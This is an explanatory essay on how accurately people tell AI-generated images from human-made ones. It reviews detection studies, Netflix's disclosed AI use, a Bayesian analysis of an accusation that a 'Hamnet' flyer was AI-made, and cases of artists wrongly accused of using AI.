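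The closest evidence to an ordinary social media argument comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members post pictures, videos and sound clips and debate whether they are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied about a year of its posts, up to April 2026. In 285 cases the person posting knew the answer and revealed it afterwards. The forum's collective verdict, which a bot worked out from the first 12 hours of comments, was right 72% of the time. It got 55 of the 166 real posts wrong. Individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time.

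In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose 120 difficult cases, mixing real images from the web with images generated by Midjourney. The 165 participants were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz used pictures meant to be more typical. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments that some 12,500 players made in the first eight days of August 2024. Each game had 15 pictures, drawn at random from about 350 real and 700 AI-made ones. Players were right 62% of the time. Roca and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but their totals imply one of about 41%.

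Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran another public quiz, described in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. In its main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 people judged 149 real photographs and 450 AI images of people. The team had picked the AI images from over 3,000 for their realism. Excluding the easiest pictures, participants answered correctly about three quarters of the time.

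The most useful comparison for artworks is an older study, *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024). It tested 177 ordinary internet users, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 artists with experience of identifying AI images. Each person judged 20 works from a collection in seven styles, including anime, oil painting and watercolour. The ordinary users got 59% right, the professionals 75% and the 13 experts 83%.

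The table gives the two rates for each test. The d' values follow from them by the formula above.

| Test | Who judged what | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Blog readers, artworks | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Adults, portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Elmas | Reddit forum, mixed media | 80% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Roca and colleagues | Quiz players, mixed pictures | 63% | 41% | 0.6 |
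| Kamali and colleagues, 2025 | Quiz players, photographs of people | 76% | 26% | 1.3 |
| Ha and colleagues | Ordinary users, artworks | 59% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Ha and colleagues | Professional artists, artworks | 75% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Ha and colleagues | Expert artists, artworks | 85% | 21% | 1.9 |

The artists' advantage reflects real skill, since they identified more AI works than the ordinary users and also mistook fewer human-made works for AI. Even so, the experts misjudged about one human-made work in five.

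The choice of pictures probably explains much of the remaining spread in results. Judging a clean portrait of one person is a different task from judging a landscape, which was among the hardest subjects for Microsoft's players. So no single figure describes how well people tell AI images from human-made ones, and anyone who quotes one in a headline should specify which pictures it refers to.

*Seeing is not always believing* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early test, also found a high false-alarm rate, with people mistaking a third of real photographs for AI images. By contrast, the 37 children in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* tended to call things human-made, and they had almost no ability to tell AI content from human-made content (d' was about zero).

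Almost all of these results come from tests of older generators than those available when the *Hamnet* dispute began. The quiz pictures date from 2024 and the AI portraits from July 2025, although the papers about them are more recent. People probably recognize fewer of the images made by newer generators. Newer generators don't change human-made pictures, so the rate at which people mistake those for AI should change only if viewers become more or less willing to call a picture AI.

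### Which human-made pictures people take for AI

Of the thousand or so pictures in Microsoft's quiz, only three fooled more than 80% of the players who saw them, and all three were real photographs from the United States national archives. Only 12.6% of players were right about the hardest one, which shows American troops in Afghanistan in strange light, with helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have learned to associate AI with an over-refined, studio-like finish, and that these photographs had that finish too. The AI pictures most often mistaken for real ones looked realistic but not professional.

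Kamali and colleagues found a similar spread in 2025. The share of viewers who recognised a real photograph as real ranged from 28% to 92%, depending on the photograph. Viewers recognised portraits less often than posed group shots (71% against 77%), which the team attributes partly to the retouching common in portraits. Their list of features that suggest AI includes waxy or glossy skin and a cinematic look. One participant wrote that if a certain picture was not AI, it was staged "like a movie set", a description that would also fit a genuine film still.

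The expert artists also told Ha and colleagues that AI images tend to look too clean and too detailed, so people are probably more likely to mistake a human-made picture for AI if it is over-sharp. The evidence from the photographs is indirect, though, because the pictures that fooled people also differed from the others in subject, light and colour, and nobody can say how much of the effect came from their glossy finish.

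There is less evidence about unfamiliar details. The 2025 list also includes "distorted or unconventional glyphs" and odd spelling as possible signs of AI, and most readers today would find a long s unconventional. But people do not always treat lettering as a reason for suspicion. On r/RealOrAI, some people cited garbled words as proof of AI, while others cited legible words as proof that an image came from a camera. Of the comments that cited text or fine detail, 53% concluded that the item was AI, the same share as among all the comments that Elmas classified.

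Expert knowledge can also cause false alarms. In one human-made painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of the window latch was slightly out of line with the latch. Expert artists noticed this and took it as a sign of AI, but later attributed it to a careless painter. Like the *Hamnet* accusers, they had noticed something real and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Chen and colleagues also found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human the picture looked to everyone and how often that person said "human". They did this even though 56% of the favourites were AI-made, a slightly higher share than among the other pictures. People may also be quicker to call a picture AI if they find it ugly, which could have counted against Netflix's over-sharp artwork, but this is a guess because the readers named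 only their favourites and not the pictures they disliked.

### Training, exposure and warnings

Lessons in spotting AI images can improve people's skill, though by less than some reports suggest. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a half-hour lesson on 32 American intelligence analysts. One group judged one set of 40 pictures before the lesson and another set after it, while the other group took the sets in the opposite order. The researchers report that accuracy rose by 9 points, from 72%, and false alarms fell by 14 points.

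Those headline figures look too favourable. They come from subtracting one group's improvement from the other's, but both groups had the lesson, so the difference mainly reflects which set of pictures was easier. In the published results, one group improved by about 1 point and the other by about 10, for an average gain of 5 or 6. Averaged across both groups, hits rose from roughly 78% to 86%, and false alarms fell only from about 36% to 33%.

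That is still a gain in skill. In the team's separate signal detection analysis, which does average the two groups, d' rose by 0.36 with no significant change in the threshold. The lesson also usefully included a few real photographs with ordinary faults, such as compression marks and poor focus, to teach the analysts that a fault does not prove a picture is AI.

Earlier training had less balanced results. In one experiment that the 2026 team reviews, training raised the share of AI-made faces that people correctly identified by nearly 20 points, but it also raised the share of real faces they mistook for AI by 5 points. The training probably made people mostly more skilled, but also somewhat more suspicious.

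In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons, including written tips, a game and practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The lessons raised the share of AI images people recognised by up to 13 percentage points without making them noticeably more distrustful of real ones. However, each person judged only five real photographs in a round, so the test could have missed a small rise in how often people mistook real photographs for AI images.

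The tips are also a poor fit for a film like *Hamnet*. They warn against pictures that look like "a scene from a movie" and against "incomprehensible text". Someone who applied them carefully but had never seen a long s could have flagged Netflix's picture on both counts.

Exposure without teaching seems to improve skill less. On r/RealOrAI, the odds that the forum would call a real post AI grew by about 16% a month over the year. The odds of catching an AI post grew by about 14% a month, though that trend was just short of statistical significance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. This pattern closely resembles the invented viewer above. A kinder reading is that AI images improved during the year and members had to get better just to keep up. That might explain why d' stayed steady, but not why members called a growing share of real posts AI.

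Using AI tools may make people less likely to mistake real photographs for AI images. Before their lesson, analysts who used generative AI every day falsely flagged 18.5% of real photographs, compared with 40.5% for those who rarely used it. But the daily users were only about 4 percentage points more accurate overall, so they must also have missed more of the AI images. Most of the difference seems to come from daily users needing more evidence before they call an image AI-generated. Each group had only about ten people.

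Immediate feedback can reduce excessive suspicion. In the 2025 quiz, people called 63% of the pictures fake at the start, but a smaller share after a few answers. Some of their suspicion may have been justified, because the quiz did not always have equal numbers of real and AI pictures. Pavão found only limited improvement when people repeated his test.

The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which warning people to expect artificial faces improved some of their judgments. Their eye movements changed more consistently with the warning than with whether a face was real, which suggests that they searched harder without knowing where to look.

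Labelling some items can shift trust to the others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research in which people found unlabelled items more credible when some of the others carried a warning, even after an explanation of the labelling policy. In another experiment, researchers presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. The AI label reduced trust only if readers believed they were seeing a mixture of both. A post that calls a picture "clearly AI-generated" works like an informal label for people who already know that their feeds are mixed. It could plausibly reduce the evidence they need to judge the flyer AI-made, even before they look at it, although none of these experiments tested a post like that.

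### Confidence

Confident people are somewhat better at spotting AI images, on average. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between how well people thought they could spot AI portraits and how well they did, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Expert artists were both the most accurate and the most confident of the three groups in the 2024 study.

But this compares one person with another, so it does not show that any particular confident judgment is right. Readers of Astral Codex Ten were about 5 points more confident than others when they judged their own favourite to be human-made, although favourites were no more likely than other pictures to be human-made. In research on faces that Chen and colleagues cite, the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

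The word "clearly" in Erik Anderson's post is therefore weak evidence. It might be slightly stronger evidence if it came from a professional artist or someone with a record of being right.

### From quizzes to social media

People taking a quiz know that some of the pictures are AI-made and must judge each one. Somebody choosing a film on Netflix gets no such prompt and may never consider the question, which should make false alarms rarer per viewing than in the experiments. But a vast number of people see a picture on a streaming service, and only those who suspect something have a reason to post. If just 1% of 100,000 viewers took a human-made picture for AI, 1,000 people could make the accusation, and one post is enough to start an argument. The false-alarm rate in a quiz therefore cannot show what share of public accusations are wrong, which also depends on the base rate, the share of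 such pictures that are AI-made.

People scrolling through a feed also look quickly. In the 2025 quiz, Kamali and colleagues randomly limited how long people could see each image. People correctly identified 72% of both real and AI images after one second, and 77% after five. Looking for longer raised their accuracy on AI images to 82% at 20 seconds, but did not help with real photographs. Looking longer at the *Hamnet* flyer might not have shown the accusers that it was real, because they lacked a fact about old printing.

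Outside information can supply such a fact, but people seldom look for it. Only 4% of the r/RealOrAI comments cited checking where an item came from, and those comments were much less likely than the rest to conclude that the item was AI. The forum discourages members from posting the answers to its challenges, so people elsewhere may check more often.

Quizzes also offer only two answers, "AI" and "human", which may be too few for a film advertisement. Microsoft's quiz included real photographs in which software had replaced one object with an AI-made one, and neither answer fully describes such a picture. Players identified fewer than half of these correctly.

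The Astral Codex Ten test left out garbled text, and Ha and colleagues had the signatures cropped from the human artworks in theirs. Both decisions made the tests fairer, but as a result the tests provide little evidence about how often people mistake genuine lettering for an AI error.

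## Netflix's use of AI and how likely the accusation was to be right

Netflix does not seem to have published what share of its artwork is made with AI. But by 23 August 2026, a viewer could have known a good deal about the company's use of AI, and much of it gave some reason for suspicion.

### Pictures that people had already criticised

The best-supported case was the *Arcane* picture, which fans criticised in November 2024 because somebody seemed to have extended it with AI. Riot Games made the series with the French studio Fortiche. According to Creative Bloq (2024), the giveaway was the character Vi's malformed hand. Alex Shahmiri, who leads the *Arcane* brand at Riot, replied on X that Riot had "a strict stance of no AI" for the series and called the image "a mistake".

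That nearly confirms it, since Shahmiri thanked the person who complained and did not dispute that somebody had used AI. But Shahmiri works for Riot and could not speak for Netflix. Creative Bloq's writer presumed that someone at Netflix had knowingly used AI and that Riot had then asked for the picture's removal. If that guess is right, Netflix altered a partner's artwork in a way the partner would have refused. The same could happen to a film like *Hamnet*, which also came from outside the company.

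The evidence is weaker for *Chef & My Fridge*, the Korean cookery show whose thumbnail drew criticism in January 2025. Creative Bloq thought an image generator had probably made the whole picture, but Netflix did not confirm it. The fridge had piles of plates inside and handles on the wrong side of its doors, where they would have stopped the doors closing. The handles are a better sign of AI than a strange letter on an old flyer, because they are hard to explain in any ordinary way.

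Two other disputes were less clear. Critics accused Netflix of using AI to manipulate photographs of Jennifer Pan, a convicted murderer, in the documentary *What Jennifer Did*. RedShark News noted the following year that the company had still not commented. The poster for *Enola Holmes 3* is a closer comparison because it was advertising, while the photographs of Pan were part of the programme itself. Fear's *New Enola Holmes 3 poster slammed with AI allegations* describes trees that grow out of nothing, unfinished buildings and warped hands. Viewers disagreed about whether AI or bad Photoshop work was to blame.

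People know about these pictures because somebody complained. A list of complaints can't show how common AI is in Netflix's artwork, because it leaves out AI pictures made well enough that nobody complained and may include badly retouched photographs that were mistaken for AI.

### What Netflix had disclosed about its productions

Netflix has been open about AI in some of its productions. In January 2023, Netflix Japan announced that *Dog and Boy*, a three-minute animated short by WIT Studio, used AI-generated images for all its backgrounds. The company called this an experiment to help an industry short of workers. Fortune (2023) reported that artists accused Netflix of trying to avoid paying people.

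In 2025, Netflix described a sequence in the Argentine series *The Eternaut* as the first final footage made with generative AI in one of its original series or films. Cartoon Brew pointed out that *Dog and Boy* had come earlier. Both can be right if "footage" excludes animated backgrounds, but the disagreement shows that claims about AI use depend heavily on what the speaker counts.

Netflix's interest in AI grew in 2026. In March it announced that it was buying InterPositive, a company founded by Ben Affleck that makes AI tools for film-makers. An AI version of the voice of Gene Wilder, the actor who died in 2016, followed in July. The AI voice might have made a viewer more suspicious of Netflix in general, but it concerned sound and is very weak evidence about how a picture was made.

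On 16 July, Netflix made a much broader disclosure, telling investors in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its creative partners had used generative AI workflows in "roughly 300 of our titles" that year. The next day, GamesRadar+ went further than Netflix's own wording in *Netflix admits to using GenAI* (2026), telling readers there was a good chance they had watched "content created with AI".

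In the shareholder letter, "used" covers everything from early concepts and pre-visualization (making rough versions of planned scenes) to post-production and delivery. Most of the work was in post-production. Netflix didn't say how much AI a title had to use to be on the list. It named only three examples, *Glory*, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and *The American Experiment*, whose makers used AI for things like larger crowds and historical battles.

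The amount of AI can therefore vary widely between titles. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix had made 17 minutes of one documentary with AI, twice as fast and at half the usual cost. By contrast, the producers of *Billionaires' Bunker* used AI before filming to explore costumes and sets, according to Netflix's *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), so its viewers may never have seen an AI-made image. Either use would apparently count under the July 2026 wording.

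In October 2026, Sung Q Lee, the Netflix executive who oversees production in the Asia-Pacific region, gave more detail about the uses, mentioning pre-visualization, production design, set dressing, editing and visual effects. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026) dates the "about 300" titles to the past few years, whereas the shareholder letter dates them all to 2026. Lee provided no list of titles, so outsiders can't check which period is right.

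None of this shows how often title pictures are made with AI. The figure of 300 counts productions, and Netflix did not say out of how many, so the figure cannot be converted to a share of productions. A production may also use AI for its battle scenes but not for its title picture, or the reverse. *Hamnet* is probably not among the 300, because Netflix was describing work by its own creative partners and only licensed this film.

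### The guidance for film-makers

Netflix had also published rules on AI, which *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* (Parisi, 2025) reported in August 2025. The rules require production partners to tell Netflix about any intended use of generative AI. For many low-risk uses, telling a contact at the company may be enough.

TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes the conditions for that easier route. The output must not copy recognisable features of protected work, and the tools must not store production material or train on it. Partners should use a secure business system where possible. The AI-made material must be temporary and not part of the final deliverables, and AI must not replace performances or union work without consent. A partner who cannot meet all the conditions, or is unsure, must ask for further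 guidance and may need written approval.

Netflix's guidance restricts AI in finished work but does not ban it. Partners can deliver AI-made material if Netflix approves in writing, so a viewer could not have concluded from the rules that a picture on Netflix must be free of AI.

Netflix's guidance requires written approval for AI-made visual elements that are central to a story, while Cartoon Brew lists background signage and incidental posters among the low-risk uses. The playbill in *Hamnet* prompts Agnes to go to London, so an AI-made version would probably have needed approval if Netflix had commissioned the film. But the guidance is for people "producing content for Netflix", and Netflix only licensed the film from Focus Features. The published passages also cover only what appears in a production, not the artwork that advertises it.

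### Who makes the title pictures

Studios once supplied most of the pictures on Netflix. Netflix said in a 2016 blog post, reproduced by BINUS University (2021), that some of these pictures were meant for roadside billboards and did not work well on the service. Its Creative Services team began producing several versions for each title, working with the studios and sometimes with Netflix's own designers.

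The company then began choosing different pictures for different viewers. Someone who watches a lot of romances might see a couple, for example, while a comedy fan sees a comedian from the same film. This requires a lot of artwork, which the company credited to teams of artists and designers in a post reproduced in Marketing Magazine's *Artwork personalisation at Netflix*. Moore's *What Can And Can’t Go In Netflix Artwork or Thumbnails* reports that each new title gets dozens of files in various sizes and formats. It also summarises Netflix's rules for artwork, whose categories range from swearing to disputed borders on maps and do not include AI.

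Netflix may therefore have made the *Hamnet* picture even though it did not make the film. John describes the picture as a close-up of the flyer. A cinema poster would more likely feature Jessie Buckley and Paul Mescal, so a close-up of a prop looks more like one of the extra versions made for a streaming service, though this is only a guess.

There is better evidence that Netflix uses AI somewhere in its promotional work. In October 2025 it told shareholders that it was using generative AI to adapt promotional material into different languages. In its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (January 2026), it mentioned AI tools for "merchandising", which help it show each viewer suitable titles. In its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (April 2026), it wrote that it was using generative AI to "improve the breadth and quality of our promotional assets".

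The April statement is more relevant to the *Hamnet* accusation than the 300 titles because it is about advertising, but it is vague. "Promotional assets" can include trailers as well as pictures, and improving their quality could mean anything from sharpening a photograph to generating a new one.

A more specific source is a Netflix advertisement on Jobverse, a recruitment site, for a job leading the evaluation of artwork. The duties include using AI to create promotional assets for launches. The copy on the site has no clear date, so it may not have been available to a viewer in August. The advertisement is good evidence that Netflix wants to use AI to help produce its artwork, but it does not show how many pictures are affected.

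Netflix could have used AI in many pictures even if they are a small share of its artwork. On its recruitment pages, Netflix describes producing millions of promotional assets for 190 countries in more than 40 languages. If AI had a part in 1% of a million pictures, that would be 10,000 pictures, and a viewer could come across many of them.

### What the lettering should have changed

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a starting estimate with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

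new odds = starting odds × (chance of the evidence if AI-made ÷ chance of the evidence if human-made)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the evidence makes it more likely that the picture was made with AI, and if it is below 1, less likely.

In this example, which uses invented percentages, a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the *Hamnet* picture is AI-made before looking at the lettering. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The viewer also thinks that odd lettering appears in 30% of AI-made pictures and 2% of human-made ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15. Seeing odd lettering therefore raises the odds to 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new probability, which is 3.75 ÷ 4.75, or about 79%.

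But this picture shows a flyer from about 1600. Suppose that half of all human-made versions of such a flyer would have a letter that looks wrong to modern readers, because designers often copy old printing. If the figure for AI-made pictures stays at 30%, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, which makes the lettering weak evidence against AI. The odds that the picture was made with AI fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and the probability from 20% to about 13%.

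The accusers may have had a sensible view of Netflix and of how often image generators garble text, but they compared the flyer with the wrong group of human-made pictures. They judged it as a modern poster, on which a designer would hardly ever use an f-like letter for the s in "first". They should have compared it with other human-made pictures of old printing, where such letters are common.

The information they needed to choose that class was on Netflix's *Hamnet* page, where the description begins "In 16th-century England". Knowing the period could have made them wonder whether printing looked different then, though it would not have told them about the long s.

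Even that doubt would have made a large difference. Suppose a viewer who has never heard of the long s thinks it equally likely that odd letters are rare on human-made versions of old flyers, at 2%, or common, at 50%. The average is 26%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 and raises the probability of AI only from 20% to 22%. A viewer who knew nothing about old printing could therefore have avoided the mistake by allowing for what they didn't know.

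### How much depends on the invented figures

The 30% figure for AI-made pictures may be too low for old flyers. A designer might ask the generator for a long s, or the generator might add one unprompted, so odd-looking letters could be more common in AI-made versions of old flyers than in AI pictures generally. If they appeared in 50% of those versions, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the lettering would not be evidence either way.

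If half of the human-made versions would also have odd lettering, the lettering can at most double the odds of AI. Even if every AI-made version had odd lettering, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.50 = 2, and the probability of AI would rise from 20% to 33%, far short of 79%.

The starting figure makes more difference. The table shows the chance of AI after a viewer has taken the lettering into account.

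| Starting chance | Compared with modern posters (ratio 15) | Compared with flyers from 1600 (ratio 0.6) | Highest possible for such flyers (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 3% | 10% |
| 20% | 79% | 13% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 38% | 67% |
| 80% | 98% | 71% | 89% |

Whatever probability someone starts with, comparing the flyer with modern posters makes the lettering look like much stronger evidence than it is. But someone who started at 80% would still think AI more likely than not after learning about the long s. Their disagreement with John would be about Netflix, so more facts about old printing would not resolve it.

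Nobody outside the companies has figures on how often they use AI in their pictures, so starting estimates can differ widely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Netflix and the distributor are equally likely to have made the picture, and that AI has a part in 30% of Netflix's pictures and 10% of the distributor's. The starting estimate is then the average, 20%. Someone who thinks Netflix uses AI in most of its artwork would start much higher, and someone who thinks the *Arcane* picture was a rare lapse would start lower.

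Later disputes, such as the one in November 2026 over *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, may affect how suspicious people should be of Netflix now. Anderson could not have relied on them in August, so they don't make his accusation any better justified.

The starting figure also depends on what "AI-generated" means. The chance may be fairly high if the term covers any use of AI, but it is lower if the term covers only pictures made entirely with AI.

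The picture's over-sharp look could also be evidence. Suppose it is twice as common in AI-made pictures as in human-made ones. Multiplying the odds of 0.15 by 2 gives 0.30, or a probability of about 23%. This step is valid only if the look and the lettering are independent evidence. Heavy sharpening may have caused both, in which case counting both in full would count one cause twice.

None of these adjustments comes close to justifying the claim that the picture was "clearly AI-generated". If "clearly" means a chance of at least 95%, a viewer who compared the flyer with modern posters would have had to start at about 56% to reach that. A viewer who understood the lettering and compared the flyer with ones from 1600, using a ratio of 0.6, would have had to start at about 97%, already almost certain that the picture was AI-made.

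## Whether accusations of AI use have gone too far

John's wider claim, that accusations of AI use are getting out of hand, needs support from other cases. He offers only one, the dispute over an art book for the film *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*. He says the suspicion in that case proved legitimate, but nobody has shown this.

The claim that accusations of AI use have gone too far could mean that people make too many, that too many are wrong, or that the wrong ones do too much damage. There is good evidence that wrong accusations have harmed individual artists. There is much weaker evidence about how many accusations are wrong, and we can't work that out from the famous cases.

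### Four comparable disputes

The table sets the *Hamnet* picture beside four other disputes over commercial art.

| Picture | What viewers noticed | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for *Magic: The Gathering*, January 2024 | Visible flaws | The company denied using AI, then admitted it | Accusation right |
| *Fantastic Four* poster, February 2025 | A three-fingered hand, repeated faces | Marvel denied using AI | Unresolved |
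| *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* concept art, August 2026 | Merged taxis, a sign reading "DEII", tangled fire escapes | Someone who claimed to have laid out the book blamed Photoshop | Unresolved |
| *Masters of the Universe* concept art, August 2026 | No particular flaw reported | The studio that drew it confirmed using AI | Accusation right |
| *Hamnet* picture, August 2026 | Odd lettering | None from the companies | Unfounded as argued from the lettering, but unresolved |

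Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of the card game *Magic*, looks worst in these disputes. Creative Bloq's *Magic* (2024) reports that fans found flaws in a promotional picture from the company, which had publicly committed to using human artists. Wizards first denied using AI, then admitted to "some AI components" and blamed an outside supplier. Dave Rapoza, an illustrator who had worked for the company for nearly 17 years, quit over it.

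If the supplier was responsible, Wizards may have believed its own denial, which Creative Bloq treats as an attempt to hide the truth. An honest mistake would be more worrying than a lie for anyone who relies on such statements, because it would show that a company may not know what went into its own advertisement.

The *Fantastic Four* poster shows a crowd waving flags, and one of the hands has only three fingers. PetaPixel's *Disney and Marvel Deny Using AI in 'Fantastic Four' Movie Poster* complains that Marvel never explained the hand, and guesses that the poster combines generative AI with Photoshop. Creative Bloq's *The Fantastic Four controversy shows AI has ruined poster design* (2025) is more inclined to believe Marvel's denial. It suggests that the person in the crowd was originally pointing and that an artist added the flag later. It also suggests that the repeated faces look more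 like old-fashioned compositing, in which a designer combines parts of several pictures. Either account could be true, and Marvel has not released anything that would show which is correct.

The *Masters of the Universe* case is the simplest. On 23 August 2026, the day Anderson posted his screenshot, another X user said that the film's concept art, the exploratory drawings that artists make while planning a film, was AI-generated. Somebody asked Chromatic Studio on Instagram about its costume sketches for King Randor. According to Foley, the studio replied, "Yes, we use AI as a tool when it speeds production up," and added that the design work was its own. The reply establishes that the studio used AI, but not how much of each sketch came from it.

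### How the *Spider-Man* dispute ended

The *Spider-Man* dispute hasn't ended, at least in public. It concerns "Big City, Little Spider", a view of New York by the concept artist Scott McInnes. Wilding (2026), in *Spider-Man*, an article for the fan site ComicBookMovie.com, notes that it is one of hundreds of pieces in a book. Wilding also lists the remains of a taxi in the middle of the road, fire escapes that run together and a sign that reads "DEII" instead of "DELI". Fear, in *The Spider-Man AI scandal shouldn't be a surprise*, adds warped traffic lights and windows in nonsensical places.

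Some writers took these details as proof. Hargrave (2026) wrote in *Spider-Man*, a 21 August article for another fan site, The Direct, that Marvel had been "caught using AI". Fear also used the word "caught".

Gizmodo's *Spider-Man* article gave a more complicated account two days later. A Reddit user called StingRe, who claimed to have laid out the book, had written that, as far as they knew, the book contained no AI art. StingRe suspected Photoshop's long-standing fill tool, which covers a gap by copying the pixels around it. If the artist had removed a watermark from between two taxis, the tool could have joined the taxis.

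Comic Basics' *Spider-Man* (2026) attributes a similar explanation, cloning and photobashing, to the book's publisher. Photobashing means building a picture by cutting, cloning and painting over photographs. This may be StingRe's account repeated with a more official-sounding source.

The explanation accounts for some of the oddities well. Copied pixels could merge two taxis or turn an L into an I by covering its foot, but they explain warped traffic lights less easily. StingRe was also guessing at the process, because a layout designer usually receives finished pictures and does not watch artists make them.

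StingRe acknowledged hearing that freelancers had used AI to fill in backgrounds in some of their artwork, and wrote that any art flagged for this either never reached StingRe or was removed from the book. If this anonymous source is right, "legitimate" fairly describes the suspicion that artists working on the film had used AI. But AI use would still be unproven for McInnes's picture, which is what people were complaining about.

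Disney had not commented when Gizmodo published its article. John had already cited the case as settled when GeekTyrant's *SPIDER-MAN* reported in late August that "Nothing has been confirmed".

The closest thing to an official answer came in December, when Kevin Feige, head of Marvel Studios, told a South Korean news channel, "We have not used AI yet in Marvel films." Mathai (2026), in *Marvel Officially Confirms No AI Used In Avengers*, points out that this wording leaves out television, where Marvel did use AI for the opening credits of *Secret Invasion*. It may also leave out concept art, which helps people plan a film but doesn't appear in it.

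Feige's statement is more useful for the latest accusation. On 5 December, Winter is Coming's *If Marvel used AI in Avengers* (2026) suggested that one shot in the trailer for *Avengers: Doomsday* might be AI-made, but conceded that this was unconfirmed. Feige's denial is about the films, so it covers that shot if it appears in the finished film. Ortiz (2026) reports the same statement in *Kevin Feige Says Marvel Has 'No Interest' in AI-Generated Scripts or Performances*, remarks that fans may think otherwise, and links to the *Fantastic Four* dispute. That dispute was about a poster, which a denial about films does not cover, so people who doubted Marvel in February 2025 have little reason to stop.

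### Why famous cases give no error rate

Of the four accusations in the table besides the one against *Hamnet*, two were right and two remain open, so anywhere from none to half of the four could be wrong. Including *Hamnet* raises the upper limit to three in five. This range covers only five disputes, which became known because they involved famous films and games.

Most accusations never reach a news site. A commenter calls a picture slop, a few people agree and the discussion ends. AI-made pictures that nobody suspected are also missing from news coverage, as they were from the complaints about Netflix.

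A company can confirm an accusation by admitting it used AI, but a denial alone doesn't refute one, as the *Magic* case showed. Accusations against companies therefore tend to be confirmed or left unresolved rather than disproved. Individual artists more often publish their working files, so accusations against them are more likely to be clearly disproved. Someone could conclude that the public is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, depending on whether they collected only company cases or only artists' cases.

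How common AI-made music is depends on whether one counts uploads or listening. *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article in the Chinese music publication 音乐先声 on how musicians can prove their innocence, cites figures from the streaming service Deezer. Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-made songs a day, and in June 2026 these made up more than half of new uploads, but they accounted for only 1–3% of listening. It would therefore be reasonable to suspect that a random new upload was AI-made, but absurd to be equally suspicious of a song picked from what people actually play.

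Those figures also make it hard to believe John's suggestion, made in an aside, that accusations of AI art are perhaps more common than AI art itself. Nobody has counted the accusations, but there would have to be an extraordinary number of them to exceed the amount of AI music reaching even one music service.

The best evidence that suspicion is growing comes from the Reddit forum described earlier, whose members became more likely over a year to call real posts AI. This trend on one forum devoted to judging whether posts are AI supports a milder claim than the one in John's headline.

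### What a wrong accusation does to an artist

In December 2022, moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members, removed a digital illustration by Ben Moran called *A Muse in Warzone* and banned Moran for breaking the forum's rule against AI art. VICE's *'I Don't Believe You'* describes how Moran appealed, denied using AI and offered to show how they had made the picture. A moderator wasn't persuaded and, according to Artnet News, replied that AI "can do better in seconds what might take you hours" and barred Moran from sending further messages for 30 days.

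PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated* explains that Moran was the lead artist of a Vietnamese studio that works on commission. A colleague started the picture, and Moran finished it as a possible cover for a fantasy novel. So many Reddit users protested that the moderators made the forum private for several hours. One protest picture received 125,000 upvotes. A moderator later said that moderators are unpaid volunteers who sometimes have bad days.

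That excuse is partly fair, since volunteers can't investigate every picture on a forum that size. But Moran had offered evidence, and the moderator had refused it. Moran also had an advantage over most artists, because the story went viral and thousands of strangers took their side.

Benn Jordan, who makes YouTube videos, described more routine accusations in *Not Everything is AI Art* in October 2026. He writes that for about two years, viewers have commented under every video he posts to accuse him of using AI artwork. Some of the accusations were about a font, which makes them similar to the *Hamnet* dispute.

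For a recent video, Jordan hired a comic-book illustrator, sent him a recording and asked him to draw it as a page from an action comic. Jordan then separated the drawing into layers and animated them. Viewers called the result AI. Jordan identifies the illustrator only as Steve, because he fears the accusations could damage Steve's reputation. Freelancers get work partly by being credited, so Steve lost a credit that might have brought him work, even though Jordan knew the accusation was false.

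Jordan also admits that a couple of the licensed images in his videos were AI-made and that he failed to recognise them. This admission makes him more believable. It also means some of his critics may have been right about a particular image while being wrong about nearly everything else.

Evidence that a person made a work doesn't always stop the accusations. The comic artist David Revoy draws by hand and publishes timelapses, speeded-up recordings of himself at work. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) reproduces dozens of comments that call his work AI-generated anyway, and writes that they are getting stronger. He suspects that image generators were trained on more than 20 years of his online art. If so, their pictures may resemble his, and viewers who know those pictures better than his work may mistake his work for AI output. The comments he collected don't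 establish that this happened, or what share of his readers make the mistake, but the explanation is plausible.

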